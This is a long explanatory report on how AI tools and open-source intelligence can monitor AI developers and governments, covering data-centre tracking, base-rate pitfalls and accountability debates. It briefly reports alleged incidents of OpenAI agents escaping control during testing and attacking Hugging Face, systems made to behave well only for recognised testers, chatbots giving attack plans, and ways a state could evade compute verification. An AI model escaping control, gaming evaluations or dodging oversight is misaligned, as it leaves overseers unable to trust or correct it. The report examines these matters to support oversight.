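# Using AI to monitor and forecast the conduct of AI developers and governments

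## Who is watched, what evidence they leave, and what AI adds

AI developers are the companies and state bodies that build the most capable AI models. Outsiders monitor these developers and governments by collecting and interpreting evidence of what they are doing, with or without their cooperation. These outsiders include regulators, journalists, campaign groups, research institutes and rival states. Much of the work is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation using information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as company records, satellite images, permits and social media posts. The practice predates the term. *The AI Spy*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how the BBC's monitoring service listened to radio broadcasts during the Second World War to follow what the enemy was doing. Since then, the volume of public material has grown beyond what any human team could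 read, but AI tools can now process much of it.

### The conduct at issue

Outsiders mostly want to know how much compute (the capacity of specialised chips used to train and run AI models) a developer is building, which models it is training and releasing, whether it keeps its safety promises, and what it asks of legislators.

AI developers can change their promises with little notice. On 25 February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, revised its published safety policy and all but removed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safety mechanisms. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board complained in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026) that the company did this quietly while many people were cheering its chief executive for standing up to the US government. Developers also change their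 lobbying positions. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, California's AI safety law, in 2025, but announced in August 2026 that the law should go further (Fortune, 2026).

Governments regulate AI, buy and use it, and make agreements with one another about dangerous technology. Anthropic's dispute with Washington was about government purchase and use. The company had resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US Department of Defense labelled it a "supply chain risk", which some commentators saw as political retaliation. It also came out that the US military had already used an Anthropic model in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Regulation may also need watching. The same essay in Just Security criticises Gabon for suspending Facebook and TikTok, which the government said it did to fight false information and cyberbullying.

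Governments also do much of the monitoring. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which set out how they will test models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how the work is divided between companies, which design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies, which check the claims.

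### Monitoring, verification and forecasting

A dispute over one data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how these activities differ. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began building Colossus 1 there in 2024 and powered it with gas turbines. On 9 April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group campaigning against the turbines, obtained aerial photographs of the site. According to the group's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the photographs showed 35 turbines, more than double the number previously disclosed. This was monitoring, because the group wanted to find out what was at the site and was not testing a particular statement.

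Days later the mayor of Memphis, speaking for xAI, said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. The group flew over again on 24 April with a thermal camera, and the images showed more than 30 in operation. An ordinary photograph could not have shown this, because hot and cold turbines look alike in ordinary light. The second flight was an example of verification, which means checking a specific claim against evidence that the person making it does not control.

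Forecasting puts a probability on something that has not happened yet. At the end of April 2025, a forecaster might have asked how likely the county was to permit any of the turbines before August. The county had not yet decided, so no camera could have recorded the answer. It permitted 15 of the turbines in July. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for AI tools from a research organisation, makes a similar distinction, saying that automated OSINT helps people understand what is really going on, while forecasting helps them anticipate what will happen.

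Arms controllers, who have done this work the longest, use the terms a little differently. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to a treaty obligation, and verification as a judgment, made at the political level, on whether a party is complying. With companies' promises, as with treaties, somebody has to decide whether the facts amount to a breach, because the facts alone seldom settle it.

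### Three kinds of evidence

The turbines are a physical trace, as are chips, cooling equipment and power lines. These are hard to hide at the scale of modern AI. The largest data centres draw as much power as small cities, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, whose database tracks them using satellite images and permits. The watched party can't easily explain physical traces away, but they show capacity better than use. From above, a data centre training a new model looks much like one running existing models for customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats finding the chips and showing that nobody is using them for a prohibited training run as separate tasks, each with its own methods.

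Documents are the second kind of evidence. They include permits, company filings, lobbying disclosures, safety frameworks, and the system cards that developers publish with new models to report test results. A document has a date and fixed wording, so anyone can hold its author to it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compared the framework that OpenAI had published in May with the system cards for its later models. It found none of the risk ratings that the framework had promised and accused the company of breaking SB 53 (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. The Midas Project needed no inside access to make the comparison. But the watched party writes most of these documents and decides what to include and how vaguely to word it.

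Confidential records are internal test results, incident logs, contracts and messages. They often contain answers that other evidence only suggests, but outsiders see them only if the owner agrees, an employee leaks them or a court compels disclosure. Even a subpoena may not be enough to obtain them. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026), the state said that the company had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the attorney general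 learned the number of incidents but very little about them, despite using subpoenas.

The same complaint shows that even full access to a company's internal records is less useful when the company has not noticed what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This limit applies equally to an AI auditor, a system that would read an organisation's confidential records to answer agreed questions about them.

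### From evidence to consequences

For a photograph of turbines to lead to any change at the site, someone has to collect evidence, interpret it, predict what the actor will do next, and act. AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

AI has made public material much easier to collect. An investigator of white-collar crime told Communications of the ACM that gathering data for a case can take days or weeks, and that AI now automates some of the longest chores, such as finding the social media accounts of the people involved. Machine translation lets investigators use sources in languages they can't read. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using AI tools to find permits in local government databases, though its researchers still do some of the searching and reading by hand. Hidden material is still hard to collect. In Memphis, for example, it took a thermal camera in an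 aircraft. Forethought concedes that analysis would often be most valuable where actors hide the most. It also acknowledges a problem with its own proposal, which is that once everyone can easily analyse public information, the powerful have more reason to be selective about what they reveal.

AI helps only partly with interpretation. A language model can produce three plausible explanations of a company's behaviour in seconds, but public information may not be enough to identify the right one. For example, OpenAI may have changed its position on SB 53 because it wants stronger protection against catastrophe or because it wants to hinder its competitors, and an expert quoted by Fortune thought both could be true. Using more computation to analyse the same press releases won't show which motives the company had.

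The difficulty remains even when the evidence is excellent. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one was well inland. The Soviet Union replied that it was a space-tracking radar, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, conclude that the radar broke the treaty, though it had little military value, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. They also observe that the United States made its accusation public shortly after announcing a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty, so the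 accusation was politically useful. In their view, compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgment. AI can organise the evidence, perhaps very well, but someone with the standing to judge compliance must still do so.

AI can now make at least respectable forecasts with little effort. Forethought rated the systems of early 2026 as comparable to strong human forecasters, but warned that their confidence is an inconsistent guide to their accuracy. This matters most on novel questions, where past cases offer little help, and those tend to be the important ones. A forecast is useful to a watchdog mainly because it gives the watchdog time to act. Objecting to a permit before the county grants it, for example, is easier than getting the county to withdraw it.

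AI helps least with the last step, holding the actor to account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Transparency alone does not qualify, because publishing information obliges nobody in particular to examine it. Under this definition, the forum does not have to impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Outside watchdogs similarly depend on someone else being willing to act on their findings.

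In Memphis the first two steps went very well. The thermal images were public, they contradicted the official account, and hundreds of people came to a hearing the day after the flight. But according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, county officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, despite longstanding federal policy that they did. The county later issued a permit for 15 turbines, fewer than half of those on the site. Similar turbines then appeared across the state line in Mississippi to power the next data centre, Colossus 2. In 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI over 27 of them, as its lawyers announced in Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*. AI might have sped up the drafting of that lawsuit, but it could not have made the health department act in April 2025.

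### False alarms and base rates

When documents cost little to collect and interpret, people are tempted to scan every filing, system card and permit. If few of them contain violations, most of the flags can be false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 filings contain a violation, and that a tool catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 5% of the other filings. It would correctly flag 18 filings and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980.

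| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

So the tool raises 67 flags, and 18 of them, about 27%, are right. Nearly three in four of its accusations would be false, even though it sounds at least 90% accurate. A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags, here 5%. The base rate is the share of all the cases examined that are violations, here 2%. Ignoring the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy, which Downey introduces in *Fairness and Fallacy* with the example of a positive medical test.

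The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common violations are. If 200 of the 1,000 filings contained violations, the same tool would raise 220 flags, of which about 180, or 82%, would be correct. With violations as rare as in the first example, the tool would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, one twenty-fifth of the original, for nine in ten flags to be correct. Hardly anyone knows the base rate for broken AI safety promises, so a buyer can't tell from a vendor's claim of "90% accuracy" how many flags would be correct.

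Checking each flag a second time helps a great deal if the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the tool's. If such a reviewer were exactly as accurate as the tool, about 16 true flags and two or three false ones would survive, and 87% of the accusations would be right. Two language models that misread the same ambiguous clause in the same way amount to a single check, and a tired official who clicks "approve" adds little.

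From 2013 Michigan ran MiDAS, an automated system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, without proper checks. Over two years, with no human involved, it accused more than 40,000 people and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, according to Gilman in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. In another 22,589 cases people took some part in the decision, and 44% of the fraud findings were still false, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly how much human review helped. The agency refused to explain the failure, so no one can say how much of it came from base rates and how much from bad design.

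For anyone who publishes accusations, a flag is a reason to investigate. Publishing all 67 would defame 49 innocent filers and give the 18 guilty ones a strong excuse. Before publication, someone has to read the original document and ask the accused to respond, and the wording should go no further than the evidence. Arms inspection is a good model. Ifft notes that inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation", partly because the verdict may depend on information they have not seen.

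The distinction would have been useful in a February 2026 dispute. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A careful reader could have found the ambiguity from the document alone, but whether OpenAI had broken its rule depended on what the rule meant. If a watchdog also reports how many flags it checked and dropped, readers have some way to judge its next accusation.

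## Three views of what AI can do for accountability

People could draw three different lessons from the Memphis turbines. A campaign group's thermal images contradicted the official account, so perhaps accountability mainly needs more people who can do such monitoring cheaply. But no camera shows what a chip is computing, so perhaps outsiders need a right to inspect data centers from the inside. And county officials held to their position despite the images, so perhaps a lack of evidence was never the problem.

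Each lesson has supporters in the wider debate about AI. On the open-information view, cheap AI analysis of public material can by itself greatly strengthen outside accountability. On the inspection view, the decisive facts are hidden, so accountability requires access, instruments and legal rights. On the enforcement view, information restrains the powerful only where someone can penalize them, and AI tools may help the powerful most. The writers don't use these labels themselves, and several hold parts of more than one view.

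### The open-information view

The powerful already publish a great deal about themselves, and Forethought lists financial disclosures, organisational structures, stated positions and past behaviour as examples. Few people read this material carefully, because the analysts and investigative journalists who know how are scarce and expensive. Forethought argues that, as a result, most news coverage is underinformed, while large organisations and intelligence agencies know far more than everyone else. If AI makes the analysis cheap, people who could never afford it before should gain the most.

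Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, applied the same reasoning to governments in a post on X on 4 April 2026. *AI for Government Accountability* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports his view that a lack of intelligence to process public records has limited transparency more than a lack of access to them. His example was a 4,000-page omnibus bill, a single bill that bundles many measures together. Almost nobody can read a bill that long, even though it is public.

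Karpathy borrowed his framing from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how governments collect data to make their societies "legible" to officials. Karpathy wants citizens to use AI to make the government legible to them. They could compare successive drafts of a bill, trace public spending, check legislators' votes against their speeches, and map the ties between lobbyists, their clients and the committees they approach. Blockchain.News' *AI Accountability Breakthrough* (2026) adds local councils to his list, along with alerts for regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's.

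Forethought has sketched such a tool. Someone reading the news would "double-click" on a reported action or statement and receive a short report on the likely incentives behind it, the undisclosed facts that might explain it, and what to conclude. The design has four parts, and Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February 2026 can illustrate them.

The first part is a database of hard information about organisations and people, stored alongside inferences and hypotheses from earlier analyses. For Anthropic, it might hold every version of the policy since 2023 and what the company's executives had said about each. The second part is an analysis engine, which connects a news story to the database and draws new inferences. Here it could detect that a commitment present in the versions from 2023 to 2025 had almost vanished, and link this to the chief scientist's explanation, quoted in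 Just Security, that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A summariser then reduces the results to about a page of bullet points and answers follow-up questions. The last part is integration with other software, so that users can ask a question or give the tool access to relevant data with almost no effort. The data may be private, such as a journalist's notes from a confidential interview.

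Storing old inferences lets each analysis build on earlier ones, but a guess about a company's motives stored in March may be used as background in June, when nobody remembers it was a guess. The tool would have to label its guesses permanently and withdraw anything based on a guess that turned out to be wrong.

Forethought also suggests a tool that would estimate how likely rival explanations are in a dispute. In its example, a company blames a hack on a foreign state, its competitors blame an insider, and the tool rates these explanations 23% and 77% likely. Readers could then enter their own starting beliefs. If the tool's figures treat the two explanations as equally likely at the outset, the evidence favours the insider by about 3.3 to 1. A reader who had thought a foreign state four times as likely as an insider would still lean slightly toward the foreign state, at about 54%. The tool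 would show both sides whether they disagree about the evidence or about what they believed beforehand, though it would not end the argument.

Forethought's boldest claim is that "when someone does something self-serving, this will be transparent". Its discussion of feasibility supports a weaker and much more believable claim, that three possible explanations with the evidence for each would improve on news coverage that ignores incentives. A list of possible motives can help a reporter decide whom to call, but it doesn't show that anyone acted out of self-interest.

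The argument also depends on better understanding leading to better conduct. Forethought relies on common knowledge for this step, meaning that people know something and also know that others know it. If many people have similar analyses, a company will find it harder to control the story or benefit from knowing more than everybody else. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay on AI and democracy, relies on elections instead. It cites Snyder and Strömberg's finding that more intensive newspaper coverage produced better-informed voters and harder-working legislators, and suggests that AI could multiply this effect. However, voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a legislator.

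Forethought raises several of the objections itself. People with privileged access to private information will keep a big advantage. The tool may also present its theories as more certain than they are, which does more harm as more people rely on it. To address this, Forethought proposes first building a track record in areas where motives are fairly plain and the outcome eventually becomes known, such as how companies behave around earnings announcements. It would also connect the tool to forecasting systems, so that each theory about a company's motives produces a prediction that can turn out wrong. Bad actors could use the same tools to plan schemes. Forethought's best guess is that automated OSINT would still do more good than harm, because there is so much room for improvement in using public information, "but we're not confident".

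Forethought expects accountability to depend on more than public information. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), the overview of the series, also proposes systems that would check secret data on behalf of outsiders without revealing it.

### The inspection view

Most writers who hold the inspection view work on treaties and ask how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement about AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) begins with rules that a treaty might contain, such as requiring states to test powerful models for their usefulness to weapon-makers before wide release, or to stop developing a model whose risks nobody can manage. To check compliance with either rule, an inspector first has to establish which models, data and code the other side used, and satellite images of data centres don't show this.

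Testing a developer's public products reveals only part of its conduct. As Baker and colleagues point out, a state or company may keep its worst systems private, for example if it uses them for hacking or disinformation. It may also recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses and make the system behave well for them. Even a test the developer hasn't manipulated reveals little about a model's history. If a model helps with something dangerous, the tester can't tell whether the developer's safeguards were always too weak or someone later trained them away.

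The hardware may also become harder to detect from public evidence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that a state could hide its AI development by using many small sites. Developers have usually trained their largest models in one or a few data centres, but they are getting better at distributed training, which spreads the work across distant locations. To evade a limit, a state might divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and the world already has some 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Even if splitting the work cost 30% more, a government set on cheating could afford it. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so a site doing the same work two years later would need only about 2.3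 megawatts.

A sensible cheat will choose the route inspectors guard least, so a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and OSINT as supplements, since on their own such methods either cover too little or are too easy to evade. OSINT might detect the economic or military effects of a forbidden system, but possibly only after it had done harm.

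They still find these supplements useful because evading them is difficult and risks exposure. For example, a state might build a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies know how to do that, and any of their employees could reveal the project.

On this view, outsiders need access instead. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start soon, but the more technical methods, which use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, still need years of research. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term than that timeline might suggest, because physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. The obstacle is then political, because governments have to let the inspectors in.

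A legal right of access also changes what a refusal means. Baker and colleagues note that when there is a duty to cooperate, inspectors can presume that a refusal conceals a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. Outside analysts lack this advantage however much computing power they have, because a company that ignores a journalist's question, for example, breaks no rule, and its silence proves little.

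*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies a milder version of the argument to companies, under the slogan "trust but verify". Governments should draw on developers' knowledge because developers understand their technology best, but others must be able to check their claims independently. The report therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers. It also gives figures that count against relying on voluntary disclosure. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on how much they disclose, the average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk, and 15% for the effects of models after release.

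The point about hidden sites is weaker for companies than for states. Scher and Thiergart expect companies under domestic law to be less capable of deception and more law-abiding, with staff who may report violations, and they accept that tracking data centres may be enough for them. But an outsider who knows the location of every data centre a company owns still doesn't know what it trained there.

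Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation, and concentrate information and power among those who run it.

### The enforcement view

People who hold the enforcement view think most efforts at accountability fail between finding a violation and stopping it. Baker and colleagues note that their own proposals would detect a cheat but leave someone else to penalise or stop it.

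The argument is older than the current AI industry. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), an article about holding algorithms to account, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised the assumption that people who can see into a system can understand and govern it. They observed that exposure often works through shame, which assumes that the people exposed are vulnerable to it. The political scientist Jonathan Fox reached a related conclusion in *Social Accountability* (2015), a review of projects that help citizens hold public services to account. Some of these projects supply information in the hope that citizens will organise and officials will respond. Fox argued for combining citizens' "voice" with "teeth", meaning the state's capacity to respond, including with sanctions.

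*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) applies to AI a definition of accountability much like Bovens's. The sanction can be a reward, and customers can be the forum if they can refuse to deal with a developer whose system performs badly or who explains too little about it. Someone with an excellent open-source intelligence (OSINT) tool can gather information about a developer but cannot make it answer questions or face a penalty.

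*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes two ways that disclosure rules can fall short. The enforcement gap is between what a law requires companies to disclose and the means of ensuring that they disclose it accurately. The outcome gap arises when companies comply with a rule but it does not achieve its purpose. AI could help narrow the enforcement gap by catching inconsistencies in disclosures, but it does much less about the outcome gap, where the disclosures may already be accurate.

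*California's Disclosure Gambit* (Stanford Law School, 2026) makes a similar criticism of SB 53. It notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not halted ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. It argues that disclosure disciplines conduct only when a law also sets performance standards and enforces them. The examples show that disclosure was not enough, but it may still have helped. Nobody knows how bad the crash would have been if banks had disclosed less.

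The strongest argument for the enforcement view is about incentives. Anthropic made its policy change publicly, and its chief scientist openly explained why. The company was weighing criticism against the risk of falling behind its competitors, and a better tool for detecting the change would only have added to the criticism. Altering the decision would have required imposing a serious penalty for the change or binding competitors to the same rules.

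The economist James Broughel makes a parallel argument about government in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026). He argues that an agency whose incentives stay the same may use AI to produce better-looking justifications for its decisions without making better decisions. He wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes. His argument also poses a problem for Karpathy's citizens, because an agency that knows AI will search its documents for contradictions can have AI remove the contradictions before publication.

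*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), published on 30 November, is the most pointed recent statement. In it, Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, lists alarming facts that are already public. Government investigators posing as attackers obtained workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from four leading chatbots, each in under 12 hours. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it might deploy models whose behaviour it "cannot adequately verify", and could still go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The administration, she writes, "promises impunity". The investigators and Anthropic supplied this information without the help of an OSINT tool.

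People who hold this view disagree about the remedy. The Oversight Board member writing in Just Security wants independent bodies whose decisions bind companies. Her model is the Oversight Board itself, which can overrule Meta on individual posts. For example, it had Meta restore an anti-scam video made by the Taiwanese authorities. But the board's broader recommendations do not bind Meta, and Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the board.

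*No One to Blame* (2026) reports interviews suggesting that enforcing consequences is the critical bottleneck. It warns against relying on sanctions alone, however, because the threat of punishment can discourage organisations from engaging with accountability at all. It also points out that forums have different powers. Commercial secrecy may keep information from the public, while a body that can compel disclosure is still able to act. To that extent, the inspection and enforcement views support each other, because the power to compel disclosure provides both evidence and leverage.

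The enforcement view has its own weakness, because "someone can impose a cost" can be stretched to fit almost any case. If a company changes course after bad publicity, a supporter can always find a worried investor or an annoyed customer and say that they imposed the cost. A falsifiable version of the claim would be more useful, for example that exposure rarely changes conduct unless some identifiable body has both the power to penalise that conduct and a reason to do so. Enforcement also depends on information, since even a regulator that can impose large fines can't act on a violation it never hears of.

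### Who will have the best tools

A problem for all three views is that the watched parties may use AI better than the watchers. Forethought calls its tools "double-edged swords". It expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, with most people benefiting indirectly, perhaps through better news articles. It also worries that if spending more on computation keeps improving foresight, the richest actors will use that foresight to outmanoeuvre or manipulate the rest.

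How far AI helps a watchdog catch up with a company depends largely on whether spending more on computation keeps improving the analysis. Suppose a watchdog can afford $10 of computation on a question and a company can afford $10,000. If the expensive analysis finds little that the cheap one misses, the watchdog has nearly caught up with a company that used to have many more analysts. If quality keeps rising with spending, the watchdog is better informed than before but still far behind. The company can also combine its confidential records with everything public. Broad distribution of the tools, which Forethought recommends, would help with the cost but wouldn't give the watchdog those records.

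The same ability could also serve lobbyists. *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, imagines moneyed interests using AI for "microlegislation", searching for the smallest change to a bill that would most benefit a narrow interest. The practice was hypothetical at the time of publication, though according to the essay the necessary techniques already existed. A model that can find a suspicious clause in Karpathy's 4,000 pages can presumably also help to write one that looks harmless. Hiding one such clause is also easier than checking every clause, as a citizen would have to do.

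Governments and employers can also use these tools to monitor the people who might hold them to account. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) describes how the Chinese authorities track dissidents by combining AI with cameras and social media monitoring. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it was using digital tools to search the posts of visa and green card applicants for signs of extremism or antisemitism. Many American states also let employers monitor keystrokes and facial expressions. People who expect such monitoring may be less willing to leak a document or publish a criticism. That would damage accountability on any of the three views, but most directly on the inspection view, because many of its methods depend on employees who are willing to talk.

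The tools may still do more good than harm, because governments and large companies could afford surveillance before AI made it cheap, whereas many local newspapers and campaign groups could not afford serious analysis. But an assessment of any tool has to consider how it helps the party being watched as well as how it helps the watchdog.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions. The answers may differ for a company in California and a military programme in a closed state.

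- What can outsiders see? The dispute is over whether large-scale computing will stay hard to hide if developers can spread training across small sites, and how far a count of the chips helps when their use is invisible.
- What can AI read? Karpathy's argument requires a model to find the few passages that matter in a vast record without raising too many false alarms. It also requires those passages to exist. A promise too vague to break will defeat even a perfect reader.
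- What can AI predict? Outsiders can plan around a forecast of a regulator's decision or a company's next move only if it is reliable for unusual decisions as well as routine ones.
- Which facts need access? For some, such as the size of a power supply, an outside measurement may be good enough. For others, such as the results of unpublished safety tests, there may be no substitute for entering the building or reading the files.
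- Does evasion win? Watched parties will learn how the tools work and adapt. On the open-information view, hiding must remain difficult or at least leave traces of its own. If hiding becomes cheaper faster than looking does, the case for inspection grows stronger.
- Does exposure change conduct? Open-information supporters need it to do so fairly often without a formal penalty. If it mostly works where a court, regulator or electorate is ready to act, then better monitoring will achieve most where accountability is already strong, and least where people need it most.

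## Measuring AI computing power from outside

Large-scale AI hardware is hard to hide, so outside monitoring ought to work best on it. The most detailed public test of that idea is a database of AI data centres run by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched it in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. By late 2026 it covered 99 sites around the world, which together could supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment, more than New York City uses at its peak. The researchers estimate each site's power, compute and cost from features visible in satellite images, mostly cooling fans.

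### Finding the sites

Most searches for data centres start with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched the county in Google Earth and found a large patch of recently cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they had already identified a similar Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in an Ohio business park and also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

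A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so the researchers look for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together. Cooling is the best clue. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of ordinary servers commonly uses about 10 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses more than 100. Removing that much heat usually requires large equipment outside the building or on its roof. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little direct information about a site's power, and that cooling is a good substitute.

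Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are blurry but frequent, so they are good for dating when a company clears the land or puts on a roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers an area 30 centimetres across or less.

Permits provide some details that the images don't show. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and size. Owners often buy enough backup for the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a fair guide to peak power, though the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that. Applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Companies publish some information themselves. For example, the developer Crusoe published the power capacity and number of chips for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

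Epoch AI uses AI for text research, which includes finding permits, looking for company statements on the web, and looking for a site's precise address when the images don't show it. People still read the images, identify the equipment and check every figure. In January 2026, the researchers judged that two Google buildings in Iowa were running near full capacity. They based this on water vapour rising from five of the seven cooling towers at each building, according to Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*. At an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, China, they noticed snow in the fan openings of some chillers. Warm air from running chillers would have melted it, so those chillers were probably idle.

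*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also checked sites by eye, comparing addresses with aerial images to make sure that each fell on a plausible building. The paper warns that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus, and that a new data centre may be missing from the available images.

### Software that searches the images

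Software that could find data centres in satellite images by itself would remove the need for a tip. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, a thesis at South Dakota State University, trained classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort examples into categories, to do this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, describes a newer classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

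The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is much less optimistic. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present" and doubts that anyone could reliably find even very large data centres without knowing roughly where to look. The two assessments are compatible, because recognising a data centre in a test sample is far easier than searching a country. Suppose that a million large buildings include 1,000 data centres above 10 megawatts, and that a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. It would flag about 11,000 buildings, only one in eleven correctly. Analysts with enough funding could check 11,000 images, so even this tool would be useful, but only for listing candidates for them to check.

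Software already does narrower jobs well. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used changes in vegetation in free Sentinel-2 satellite images to detect when construction began at known American sites. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres and trained a model on written records to identify those likely to be used for AI, using details such as power capacity and the type of cooling. Only 181 of 451 promising candidates had direct public evidence of AI use. Where evidence was missing, they left the site unresolved rather than counting it as free of AI. That is the right default for anyone trying to find hidden capacity, though it means the inventory cannot give a firm total.

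### From fans to chips

Epoch AI has compiled specifications for hundreds of cooling products. From these it worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is to convert heat into IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

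The overhead is there because lights and power supplies also give off heat. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch AI multiplies by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

By default it uses 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the first step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model uses these figures to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that three gallons a minute provide one "ton" of cooling, and a cooling tower ton is 4,396 watts. That gives 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1% of the estimate.

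This shows that counting fans can measure cooling capacity very well, but cooling capacity is not IT power. If the towers had no spare capacity, 210.5 megawatts of cooling would imply at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts for each building and does not explain the difference, though spare towers may account for some of it. Cleanview, a commercial tracker, lists 87 megawatts for the first building, which suggests that 79 megawatts is about right. The researchers must therefore have used more than the tower count to reach that figure, so the near-perfect match with the permit is little evidence of its accuracy.

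The number of chips depends on which chips they are:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

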